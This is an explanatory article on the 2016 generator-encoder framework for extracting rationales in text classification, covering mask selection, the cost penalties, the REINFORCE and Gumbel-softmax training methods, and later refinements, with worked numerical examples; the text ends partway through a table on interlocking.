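# The generator-encoder framework for extracting rationales in text classification

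## What problem was the 2016 design meant to solve?

The generator-encoder framework is a design for neural networks that make a prediction from a text and also pick out the words the prediction is based on. One network, the generator, selects a few words from the text. A second network, the encoder, makes the prediction from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design, which later papers abbreviate to RNP after the title. In the paper's main example, the model predicts star ratings from beer reviews.

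### From words to a rating

A network cannot compute with words directly, so its first step is to replace each word with a vector, a list of numbers. A recurrent network, a common kind of text model in 2016, then works through the text from left to right. It keeps a running state, also a vector, and updates it at every word. With $x_t$ for the vector of word number $t$ and $h_t$ for the state after that word, the whole procedure is

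$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad \tilde{y} = \sigma(W h_l + b)$$

The left-hand formula runs once per word, and the right-hand formula runs after the last word $l$ to turn the final state into the output. The output is a probability for each label in classification, or a single number when the task is to predict a rating. Lei and colleagues rescaled the beer ratings from 0–5 stars to 0–1, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the output in that range. Training adjusts $f$, $W$ and $b$ in small steps to reduce the difference between $\tilde{y}$ and the reviewer's rating.

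The network outputs a number but no explanation for it. Each word changes the network's state, so by the end of a review, every later word has altered the effect of an early one. Because $f$ is non-linear, that effect has no fixed size that anyone could look up. Lei's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2017), blamed this repeated transformation for the missing explanation. A larger model can still be easier to interpret. On the beer data, a linear model over single words and word pairs had 2.5 million weights against the network's 323,000, but each of its weights belongs to a word or pair that a person can read. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulty in linguistic terms: it is unclear how a network handles negation, for example, or combines the meanings of a sentence's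 parts.

The MIT group was thinking of medicine. In MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves*, Lei said a major reason doctors distrust machine learning is the lack of evidence, and Barzilay extended the point to any field where a wrong prediction has serious consequences. The group had already tried the method, in unpublished work, on thousands of pathology reports on breast biopsies. Jaakkola suggested that rationales might also let people influence what the model does, not just check it, because a layperson who knows nothing about training algorithms can still comment on the rationale for a particular prediction.

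### What counts as a rationale

The 2016 paper opens with a beer review with five stars for Look and four for Smell. The reviewer writes that the beer was not what they expected but was delicious, with "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", not much carbonation, and a hint of caramel in the aroma. A model that predicts the five stars for Look should also return the phrase about the colour. That phrase is the *rationale*, the subset of the text's words that the model selects to justify its prediction.

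A rationale of this kind is *extractive*, because every word in it comes from the text. An "abstractive" rationale, in the paper's terms, is instead a newly written explanation, such as "the reviewer admired the colour". Lei and colleagues confined themselves to extractive rationales, which have the advantage of being easy to represent as a *mask*, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per word. In "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color with a relatively brilliant finish", the mask that selects the colour phrase is 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0. Multiplying each word's vector by its entry in the mask keeps the selected words and blanks out the rest. Swapping the zeros and ones gives the text with the rationale removed.

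Both pieces matter for judging a rationale. *Sufficiency* means that the rationale alone supports the same prediction as the whole text. *Comprehensiveness* means that the unselected words do not suffice for the prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives each an exact form, with $X$ for the text, $R$ for the rationale, $R^c$ for the unselected words and $Y$ for the label:

$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y \mid R^c) \geq H(Y \mid R) + h$$

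Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label. The inequality requires this uncertainty to be at least $h$ higher given only the leftover words than given only the rationale.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that return rationales, turned the two properties into scores for a trained classifier. For example, suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a whole review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.40 on the review without the rationale. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and lower is better. The comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and higher is better.

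A rationale can be sufficient without being comprehensive. The colour phrase may well be enough to predict five stars, but the words right after it praise the beer's "relatively brilliant finish", so a model could perhaps still guess the rating without the colour phrase. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) requires sufficiency but does not mention comprehensiveness.

An explanation can also appeal to a reader without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output, and *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people. In work on rationales, plausibility usually means agreement with the words that people would mark as the reason. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a network that learns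 from human explanations to write its own will tend to produce sensible ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation behind the rating. The worst case Jacovi and Goldberg describe is a judge who reads a persuasive explanation of a model's forecast of reoffending and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

### The options in 2016

One could ask people for their reasons and train on those. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight phrases in film reviews that gave a reason to see or avoid the film. One of the three annotators marked up 1,800 reviews, typically highlighting eight or nine phrases in each. The researchers then made contrast copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase removed, and trained a linear classifier to be less confident about a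 copy than about the original, by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Zaidan and colleagues found that marking rationales roughly doubled annotation time for three of the four people they timed and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. People also differed over what to mark. Of the phrases one paid student highlighted, 70% overlapped with something the other had highlighted, while 42% of the other student's phrases overlapped with the first's. The finished classifier gave only a verdict, which was a more obvious limitation for extracting rationales. Zaidan and colleagues wanted better accuracy from fewer examples, so they used rationales only in training. They also found that a classifier trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. This is some reason to doubt that the words people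 mark are all a model needs, but it doesn't test sufficiency directly, because the classifier had learned from fragments and then had to judge whole reviews.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention so that a translation model could search the source sentence for the parts relevant to the next word. In a classifier, attention gives each state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, where the weights sum to one, and the classifier predicts from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The weights seemed to explain the prediction with no extra work, and by 2016 many researchers read the highly weighted words as the reason for it.

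The first difficulty with this is that the weights are soft, so a word with a small weight still contributes to the sum and no word is strictly excluded. The second is that each weight attaches to $h_t$ and not to the word itself. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that $h_t$ may already contain information from other words.

Experiments testing whether attention weights explain a model's predictions came only after the 2016 design. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined a recurrent classifier that rated a film review as negative with most of its attention on "waste". They constructed a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", and the output was still 0.01 with the rest of the model unchanged. Across a standard set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure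 of each word's importance was about 0.37. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processes each word separately, which fits the diagnosis that mixing information between neighbouring words is a large part of the problem. The reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), disputed how much such constructed weights prove and proposed other tests. According to Bastings and Filippova, however, one of those tests also found alternative weights, which suggests that attention is not always faithful.

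A newer option, published in the same year as the MIT design, was to leave the model unchanged and explain its predictions afterwards. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain one prediction, LIME deletes random sets of words from the text and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, in which copies closer to the original count more and only a limited number of words can have nonzero weights. The words with the largest weights are the explanation.

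LIME works on any classifier and can expose bad ones. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". However, LIME's explanation comes from a second model that approximates the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process has its own sources of uncertainty.

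DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention on film reviews. Attention was more plausible, meaning that it agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). LIME was more faithful by one measure, because removing its top words lowered the model's confidence more (by 0.187 on average, against 0.129). But with either method the model receives the whole text, and the highlighted words are an inference about which parts affected its prediction.

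### Two requirements and an assumption

Lei and colleagues made the selection of words part of the model. They required a rationale to consist of short, coherent phrases rather than isolated words, and to be enough on its own for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Each requirement rules out a trivial way of meeting the other. The entire review is sufficient but does not show which part mattered, and any three-word phrase is short, but most such phrases have nothing to do with how a beer looks.

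Lei and colleagues also designed the model to learn without marked rationales, which they held most practical applications require. It trains on the same data as an ordinary model, reviews and their ratings, and only the two demands guide its choice of words. Byron Wallace of Northeastern University, whose group presented a related model at the same conference, agreed that not needing marked rationales was an advantage. His model needed someone to mark a sentence as the reason for each training label, and he told MIT News that he thought Barzilay's approach was better.

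The encoder receives only the rationale, so the unselected words can affect the prediction only through the generator's choice of mask. DeYoung and colleagues regarded such models as faithful by construction and reported no faithfulness scores for them. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming this, arguing that a claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same testing as an explanation fitted afterwards.

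A rationale should be interpretable, but the encoder's error measures only whether it is sufficient. Lei and colleagues therefore required rationales to be short, on the assumption that a short selection is interpretable. They state this assumption in the 2016 paper but do not test it, and concentrate on making short selections sufficient. Ribeiro and colleagues relied on much the same idea when they capped the number of words in a LIME explanation.

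*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested whether short rationales help people understand a model's decisions. Participants saw extracts from film reviews and guessed the label that a model had assigned. When the extract was 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time, against 63% for the random baseline, and the benefit of longer extracts began to level off only at around 40% of the text. The 40% figure may not apply to beer reviews, because the extracts came from a different model than the 2016 design, and film reviews mix praise, complaint and plot summary, unlike a remark about a beer's colour. Even so, the shortest rationales did no better than the random baseline, so the link between brevity and understanding needs to be checked for each task.

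## How do the generator and the encoder work together?

The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. The model draws a mask from these probabilities and passes the selected words to the encoder. Lei's thesis gives the example of a beer that a reviewer rated five stars for Look and two for Aroma. The reviewer writes that it "pours ridiculously clear with tons of carbonation", later calls it "a real good lookin' beer", and then complains about a grainy, bubblegum-like smell. A model that predicts the Look rating should select words from the two passages of praise and leave out the complaint about the smell.

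### How the generator chooses words

The generator contains two recurrent networks. One runs through the review from left to right and the other from right to left, so each word has two states. With $z_t$ for the mask's entry at word $t$ and $x$ for the whole text, the generator computes

$$\overrightarrow{h}_t = \overrightarrow{f}(x_t, \overrightarrow{h}_{t-1}), \qquad \overleftarrow{h}_t = \overleftarrow{f}(x_t, \overleftarrow{h}_{t+1})$$

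$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\left(W^z[\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t] + b^z\right)$$

The semicolon joins the two states into one longer vector, and $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Both directions matter for a word like "good" in "a real good lookin' beer". Only the right-to-left state at "good" contains information about "lookin'", the word that connects the praise to the beer's appearance.

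Lei and colleagues built two versions of the generator. The simpler one uses *independent selection*, in which the model draws each entry of the mask separately, like tossing a differently weighted coin for every word. The probability of a whole mask is then a product over its entries:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(z_t \mid x)$$

The generator draws each word's selection separately, and the outcome of one draw doesn't affect the next. For example, if three words have selection probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mask 1 1 0, which selects only the first two, has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The probabilities still depend on context, because each one comes from states that cover the whole review. But if both words in the phrase "rocky head" have a probability of 0.5, there is a 50% chance that the mask will select one without the other.

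The other version uses *recurrent selection*, which adds a small third network to keep track of the choices so far. Its state $s_t$ takes in each choice as the model makes it, and the next probability depends on that state:

$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}) = \sigma\left(W^z[\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t; s_{t-1}] + b^z\right)$$

$$s_t = f_z\left([\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t; z_t],\ s_{t-1}\right)$$

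Now the generator can give "rocky" a probability of 0.5, and then give "head" a probability near 1 if it selected "rocky" and near 0 if it did not. It selects the whole phrase in about half of the draws and almost never selects only one of the two words. It can also avoid selecting a word it selected earlier in the review.

Independent selection can reliably produce any particular mask, including one that selects a phrase, by giving the words in it probabilities close to 1 and all other words probabilities close to 0. Lei and colleagues write that independent selection is often sufficient but cannot select phrases, and the second claim therefore seems too strong. Recurrent selection adds something only while the generator's probabilities are not yet close to 0 or 1. This fits the training runs, in which the recurrent version generally learned faster but the two ended with similar results.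 Recurrent selection also needs slightly more weights (358,000 against 323,000) and has to draw the mask's entries in order. *text_nn*, a later reimplementation, includes only independent selection.

Lei's thesis slides, *Interpretable Neural Models for NLP* (2017), illustrate the resulting distribution with five masks for the review above. One has a probability of 0.8 and the others between 0.01 and 0.1. The 2016 paper explains how to draw masks during training, but not how a trained model chooses the one rationale it shows to a user. The model could draw a mask again, or it could select every word with a probability above one half. The two methods nearly always agree when these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, drawing could give a user different rationales for the same review.

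### What the encoder receives

The encoder is an ordinary recurrent network for predicting ratings, except that it runs on only the selected words. It can predict the rating of one aspect of the beer or of several at once. When it predicts several, they all share one mask, so a reader can't tell which words led to which rating. To test the rationales, Lei and colleagues trained a separate model for each aspect.

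Both the generator and the encoder use a *recurrent convolution* as their recurrent unit. An ordinary convolution combines the words inside a window of fixed width. Lei points out that "not good", "not so good" and "not nearly as good" express similar opinions, but with the key words at different distances. The recurrent unit instead keeps a running memory in which earlier words fade gradually:

$$c^{(1)}_t = g_t \odot c^{(1)}_{t-1} + (1-g_t) \odot W_1 x_t$$

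$$c^{(2)}_t = g_t \odot c^{(2)}_{t-1} + (1-g_t) \odot \left(c^{(1)}_{t-1} + W_2 x_t\right), \qquad h_t = \tanh\left(c^{(2)}_t + b\right)$$

Here $c^{(1)}$ collects single words, $c^{(2)}$ collects pairs of words, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The unit computes $g_t$ from the current word and the previous state. Its entries lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the memory the unit keeps at each step. For example, suppose every entry were fixed at 0.5. When the unit reaches "good" in "not that good", $c^{(1)}$ contains "that" at half weight and "not" at a quarter, so the pair "not … good" contributes to $c^{(2)}$ even though the two words are not adjacent. If every entry were 0, $c^{(1)}$ would keep only the previous word, and the unit would be an ordinary convolution over two words.

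Lei and colleagues define the rationale as the words whose mask entry is 1, and describe the generator as mapping a text to a shorter sequence of words. By this definition, the model deletes the unselected words. The paper never mentions replacing them with zeros.

Deleting the unselected words has a slightly different effect from multiplying the word vectors by the mask. With multiplication, the recurrent unit would still take a step at every zero vector, and its memory would change a little each time. The encoder's final state would then depend on how many unselected words lay between the selected ones, which would give it some information about the layout of the review. Deletion prevents this, but it also places the last word of one selected phrase directly before the first word of the next.

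### The cost of a mask

Both networks train on the same cost. For a text $x$ with rating $y$ and a mask $z$, it is

$$\mathrm{cost}(z, x, y) = \|\mathrm{enc}(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared difference between the encoder's prediction and the reviewer's rating. The *length penalty* adds $\lambda_1$ for each selected word, and the *contiguity penalty* adds $\lambda_2$ each time the mask switches between selected and unselected words. Since the model draws its masks at random, training minimises the average total of these terms over all the masks that the generator might produce. An average review has about 145 words and therefore more than $10^{43}$ possible masks, so training has to estimate the gradients from a small sample of them.

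If the objective left out the squared error, the best mask would be the empty one, which incurs no penalties. Without the length penalty, the generator could select the entire review, which involves no switches and gives the encoder all the available information. The contiguity penalty is for the reader's benefit. Without it, six words scattered across the review would incur the same penalty as a six-word phrase.

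This cost doesn't quite match the definition of sufficiency, because it compares the encoder's prediction with the reviewer's rating, and training never involves a prediction from the full text. Some reviewers give a star rating that doesn't match their review as a whole, and training then favours whatever words bring the prediction closer to that rating.

### What each word has to be worth

For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.0002, 0.0003 or 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. The example command in *Learning Rationales behind Predictions*, the guide to their published code, uses the middle value. With $\lambda_1$ = 0.0003 and $\lambda_2$ = 0.0006, the penalties for some possible selections are as follows:

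| Selected words | Words | Switches | Length penalty | Contiguity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ridiculously clear with tons of carbonation" | 6 | 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0030 |
| "clear", "carbonation", "impressive", "head", "dense", "foam" | 6 | 12 | 0.0018 | 0.0072 | 0.0090 |
| "clear with tons of carbonation", "impressive rocky head", "dense layer of foam" | 12 | 6 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0072 |
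| All of a 145-word review | 145 | 0 | 0.0435 | 0 | 0.0435 |

Selecting six adjacent words inside a text adds a penalty of 0.0030, because the mask switches once where the phrase begins and once where it ends. Selecting six isolated words raises the penalty to 0.0090, because the mask switches twice for each word.

These penalties are large enough to matter next to the encoder's prediction error. When Lei and colleagues trained an encoder on whole reviews, its mean squared error was 0.0087, or a typical error of just under half a star. The penalty for the six-word phrase is about a third of that mean squared error, and the penalty for the six isolated words is slightly more than all of it. Selecting an entire review of average length would add a penalty five times as large as the mean squared error. The comparison is rough because this encoder predicted all the aspects at once, while the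 models that extracted rationales for a single aspect were trained on a different selection of reviews.

Dropping a word lowers the total loss only if the squared error rises by less than the penalty falls. Removing the last word of a phrase lowers the penalty by 0.0003, since the number of switches stays the same. Suppose the encoder predicts 0.90 for the five-star beer, giving a squared error of 0.0100. If the prediction falls to 0.89 without the word, the squared error rises to 0.0121, so keeping the word gives a lower loss. If the prediction falls only to 0.899, the squared error rises by about 0.0002, so dropping the word gives a lower loss. An isolated word has to reduce the squared error by more to be worth keeping, because removing it also removes two switches and lowers the penalty by 0.0015 in total.

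The more accurate the prediction already is, the further it must move before keeping a word is worth the penalty. When the prediction is 0.90, the last word of the phrase is worth keeping if removing it would lower the prediction by more than about 0.0015 (less than a hundredth of a star). If the prediction were exactly right, it could move by about 0.017 (nearly a tenth of a star) before the squared error grew by 0.0003, the penalty for keeping the word. The same penalty therefore removes more words from reviews whose ratings the encoder predicts accurately.

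The contiguity penalty can also lead the generator to select more words. Filling a gap between two selected words removes two switches, which lowers the total penalty by 0.0012, but each added word raises it by 0.0003. It is therefore better to fill any gap of fewer than four words, provided that the extra words don't make the prediction worse. In the table, the selection with three phrases contains all six of the isolated words and six more that fill gaps between them, but its penalty is 0.0018 lower. So a word such as "with" or "of" may be in a rationale only because it connects two useful words, and not because it affects the rating.

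This calculation gives the masks that minimize the training objective, but training only moves the generator towards them. The generator uses the same weights for all reviews and selects words without access to the rating, so it can't calculate the trade-off for each review separately. It has to learn which words, in which contexts, improve the prediction enough on average to justify their penalty.

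The penalties also have to suit the scale of the error. On AskUbuntu, the encoder learned to match similar questions, and the error took a different form. Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.008 to 0.015 there, roughly forty times those for beer reviews, and also tried setting $\lambda_2$ to zero.

### Why there are two networks

A single network could have both chosen the words and made the prediction, for instance by weighting its own states as attention does. Lei describes rationale extraction as a kind of attention that makes random choices and separates choosing words from using them. This separation was meant to give direct control over which rationales are acceptable. Both penalties depend only on the mask, so a researcher can change them, or add a new constraint on the selection, without redesigning the encoder. Lei and colleagues considered it easier to assess a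 finished rationale than to guide how the generator produces it.

The separation also allows either network to be replaced. The encoder could be a convolutional network, a network that averages word vectors, or a boosting classifier, which combines many simple rules. Lei and colleagues expected simpler encoders to work better where rationales follow stereotyped patterns. For the pathology reports, which are more than 1,000 words long but have a regular structure, Lei used convolutional networks for both the generator and the encoder.

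The encoder builds its own states from the vectors of the selected words, which contain nothing about the words around them. This has another advantage, which the 2016 paper does not spell out. It avoids the mixing of information between words that makes attention weights hard to interpret. If the encoder reused the generator's states, the state at "clear" could carry information about any other word in the review, including the complaints about the smell, and deleting those words would not reliably remove their influence.

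## How can it be trained when each word is either in or out?

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to compute how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. Training then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This only works if every step between a weight and the error responds smoothly to small changes. The encoder's computations meet this condition, but drawing the mask does not, because each word is either kept or dropped.

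Suppose the generator gives the word "clear" a selection probability of 0.70. To draw the mask, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the word if the number is below 0.70. If the number is 0.42, the word is selected. Raising the probability to 0.71 keeps the word in, so the encoder receives the same words and makes the same prediction. The derivative of the mask entry with respect to the probability is therefore zero, except at 0.42, where the entry jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative. Backpropagation through the mask would leave the generator's weights unchanged.

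The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly. When the probability of selecting "clear" rises from 0.70 to 0.71, masks that include it come up slightly more often, and the average shifts a little. But computing that average exactly requires the cost of every mask, and a text of $l$ words has $2^l$ possible masks. For a beer review of average length, a computer that checked a billion masks per second would need about $10^{27}$ years.

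The sum takes so much computation because of the encoder's error. With independent selection, the expected number of selected words is the total of the selection probabilities. But the prediction depends on the whole combination of words, so the encoder has to run again for each mask. Lei and colleagues mention that more restrictive assumptions about the two networks might make the sum feasible, but they assume only that the program can draw masks from the generator efficiently.

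### The two gradients

Let $\theta_g$ stand for the generator's weights. For one text, the expected cost is the cost of each mask times its probability, added up over all masks. The generator's weights affect the probabilities, but the cost of any given mask is a fixed number as far as the generator is concerned. The derivative is therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_g}\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y) = \sum_z \mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_g}$$

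This is still a sum over all masks, and it can't yet be estimated by drawing masks from the generator, because the terms are not weighted by the masks' probabilities. The next step is to multiply and divide each term by $p(z \mid x)$. Since the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, the sum becomes

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_g} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_g}\right]$$

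The gradient is now an average over the generator's own distribution, so the program can estimate it by sampling. It draws a few masks, runs the encoder on each to get its cost, multiplies each cost by the gradient of that mask's log-probability, and averages the results. Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the log-probability because, once a mask is drawn, its probability is a smooth function of the generator's weights.

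Researchers call this the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, after an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning. The estimator uses only the value of the loss. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that it doesn't need the derivative of the loss with respect to the sample. The generator could therefore learn even from an encoder without usable gradients, such as the boosting classifier that Lei and colleagues proposed as an alternative.

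The encoder's gradient is simpler. Its weights $\theta_e$ have no effect on the probabilities of the masks, so the derivative moves straight inside the average:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_e}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)}{\partial \theta_e}\right]$$

The two penalties don't depend on the encoder either, so its gradient comes only from the squared error. For each drawn mask, the encoder trains by ordinary backpropagation, as if the selected words were the whole text.

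Lei and colleagues call the method a "doubly stochastic gradient" because it samples randomly at two steps. Like most neural networks, the model trains on small random batches of reviews instead of the full collection. It then draws random masks for each review in the batch.

### A two-word example

For a text of two words, we can compute the exact gradient and compare the estimate with it. Suppose each word is selected independently with probability 0.5, so each of the four masks has a probability of 0.25. The cost is 0.1 if the mask selects only the first word, 0.5 for only the second, 0.2 for both and 0.6 for neither.

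The generator computes each probability from a *logit*, the number that goes into the function $\sigma$, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The derivative of a mask's log-probability with respect to a word's logit is $z_t - p_t$, where $p_t$ is the word's selection probability. Here that is +0.5 if the mask selects the word and −0.5 if it doesn't. Multiplying by the cost gives the estimate from a single draw:

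| Words selected | Cost | First logit | Second logit | First logit, mean cost subtracted | Second logit, mean cost subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| Second only | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.075 | +0.075 |
| Both | 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Neither | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Average | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

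The bottom row gives the exact gradients, −0.10 and 0. Training moves against the gradient, so the first logit should rise and the second should stay where it is. Selecting the first word always lowers the cost by a lot. Adding the second lowers it by 0.1 if the first is missing and raises it by 0.1 if the first is there, so the two effects cancel.

A single draw can still push training in the wrong direction. If the program draws the best mask, which selects only the first word, the estimate for the first logit is +0.05, so training lowers the probability of selecting that word when it should raise it. Every cost is positive, so each draw makes the drawn mask less likely, although a good mask loses less probability than a bad one. Training moves in the right direction only over many draws. The 2016 cost has the same problem, since a squared error plus two penalties can never be negative.

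The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the cost before multiplying. With the mean cost of 0.35 as the baseline, the best mask's cost becomes −0.25, and the estimate for the first logit becomes −0.125, which has the correct sign. The average estimate over all draws stays the same. The mask probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, and so does any constant multiple of it.

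The baseline reduces the standard deviation of the estimates for the first logit from about 0.18 to 0.025, so one draw with the baseline is about as accurate as the average of 50 draws without it. For the second logit, the standard deviation falls only from 0.20 to 0.10, because the second word's effect depends on whether the mask includes the first.

For a real review, the mean cost is unknown, so the baseline must be estimated too. Jang and colleagues describe several options, including a running average of recent costs and a small extra network that predicts the cost from the input. They also note that the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled entries, which is a problem for long texts. In a 145-word review, a single cost is the only feedback on 145 decisions, so if a mask contains "clear" and a useless "the", both words get the same credit for a good prediction.

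Lei and colleagues suggested extending the method with variance reduction to make training more stable. They also suggested constraining the generator's output so that it has fewer masks to search. In their experiments, both versions of the generator selected poor rationales for the first few passes through the data.

### Making the mask smooth

Later researchers mostly replaced REINFORCE with *Gumbel-softmax* sampling, which Jang and colleagues published in the same year as the 2016 design. It separates the randomness from the network's weights. With $a_t$ for a word's logit and $u_t$ for a random number between 0 and 1, the program computes the noise $\varepsilon_t = \log\frac{u_t}{1-u_t}$ and selects the word if $a_t + \varepsilon_t$ is above zero. This gives exactly the right selection probability. The only step that blocks the gradient is now the comparison with zero, and Gumbel-softmax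 replaces it with a smooth curve:

$$s_t = \sigma\left(\frac{a_t + \varepsilon_t}{\tau}\right)$$

(This is the two-option case of the formula Jang and colleagues give for any number of options.) The result $s_t$ is a fraction, and the *temperature* $\tau$ controls how close it is to 0 or 1. For a word with a selection probability of 0.5 and noise of 0.4, $s_t$ is 0.60 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1. Backpropagation can now run from the encoder's error through $s_t$ to the generator, and each word gets its own derivative instead of a share of one overall loss.

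A low temperature gives nearly binary masks but noisy gradients. At a temperature of 0.1, the derivative of $s_t$ for the same word is 2.35 if the noise is 0.05 and practically zero if the noise is 2. At a temperature of 1, the derivatives are 0.25 and 0.10. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training, though never to zero.

Fractional values don't suit rationales, because a word with $s_t$ = 0.3 still reaches the encoder at 30% strength. The *straight-through* version rounds each $s_t$ to 0 or 1 before passing it to the encoder, but computes the gradient as if it hadn't been rounded. The encoder therefore trains on binary masks, but the generator's gradient is only approximate.

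In Jang and colleagues' tests, which used images of handwritten digits rather than text, rounding sometimes removed most of Gumbel-softmax's advantage over REINFORCE. When a network with binary units had to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half, the loss was 72.0 with REINFORCE, 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 with the straight-through version. When a network had to model whole digits, the losses were 112.2, 105.0 and 111.5, so the straight-through version was barely better than REINFORCE.

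*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) offers another way to get exact zeros and ones. It draws each mask entry from a smooth distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many entries end up as exactly 0 or 1, the rest are fractions, and the gradient can be estimated without REINFORCE.

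All these methods have to multiply the word vectors by the mask, because a program can't partly delete a word. Multiplying keeps each word's position in the sequence, so some information about the layout of the review can still reach a recurrent encoder. REINFORCE needs only the final loss, so it also works when words are deleted.

Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, rebuilt the 2016 model with Gumbel-softmax "to encourage fast and stable convergence". They wanted machine-made rationales for thousands of beer reviews so that another model could learn how rationales relate to attention. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call Gumbel-softmax a standard component of rationale extraction. Their model uses the straight-through version and lowers the temperature from 5 to 0.1. Even with smoother gradients, the model isn't easy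 to tune. According to the guide to *text_nn*, which also uses Gumbel-softmax, the rationale model is "very sensitive to hyperparameters".

### Aiming at a selection rate

One of those hyperparameters is the length penalty. A fixed charge per word doesn't tell a researcher how many words the trained model will select, so Lei and colleagues had to train with several values and see what came out. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, replaced it with a penalty on the distance from a chosen selection rate $\alpha$, the percentage of words that the mask should select:

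$$\lambda_1 \left| \frac{1}{l}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t z_t\right] - \alpha \right|$$

With $\alpha$ = 10%, the target for a 145-word review is 14.5 words. Selecting 20 words on average incurs the same penalty as selecting 9. Under the 2016 cost function, dropping a word always reduces the length penalty, whereas here it does so only while the selection is above the target. This reduces the pressure towards an empty mask early in training, when the encoder can't yet use any words well.

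Bastings and colleagues keep a penalty for each selected word but adjust its size during training. The penalty rises while the model selects more than the target rate and falls while it selects less. Dai and Goebel penalize the squared difference between the actual and desired number of selected words. With targets of about 10% on film reviews, their models selected between 9.7% and 10.3% of the words on average. They apply the penalty to each text separately, so a review with one relevant phrase has the same target rate as one that discusses the subject throughout.

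### When the two networks lock each other in

Even with exact gradients and the right selection rate, training can settle on the wrong words. The encoder learns only from what the generator selects. If the early selections are poor, the encoder learns to predict well from them and gets no training on better ones. Its predictions then get worse when the generator selects better words, so training pushes the generator back to its earlier selections. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this *interlocking*.

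They illustrate it with a text of two sentences, of which the first is more informative and the generator must select one. Written as losses, their example is:

| | Encoder fitted to sentence 1 | Encoder fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
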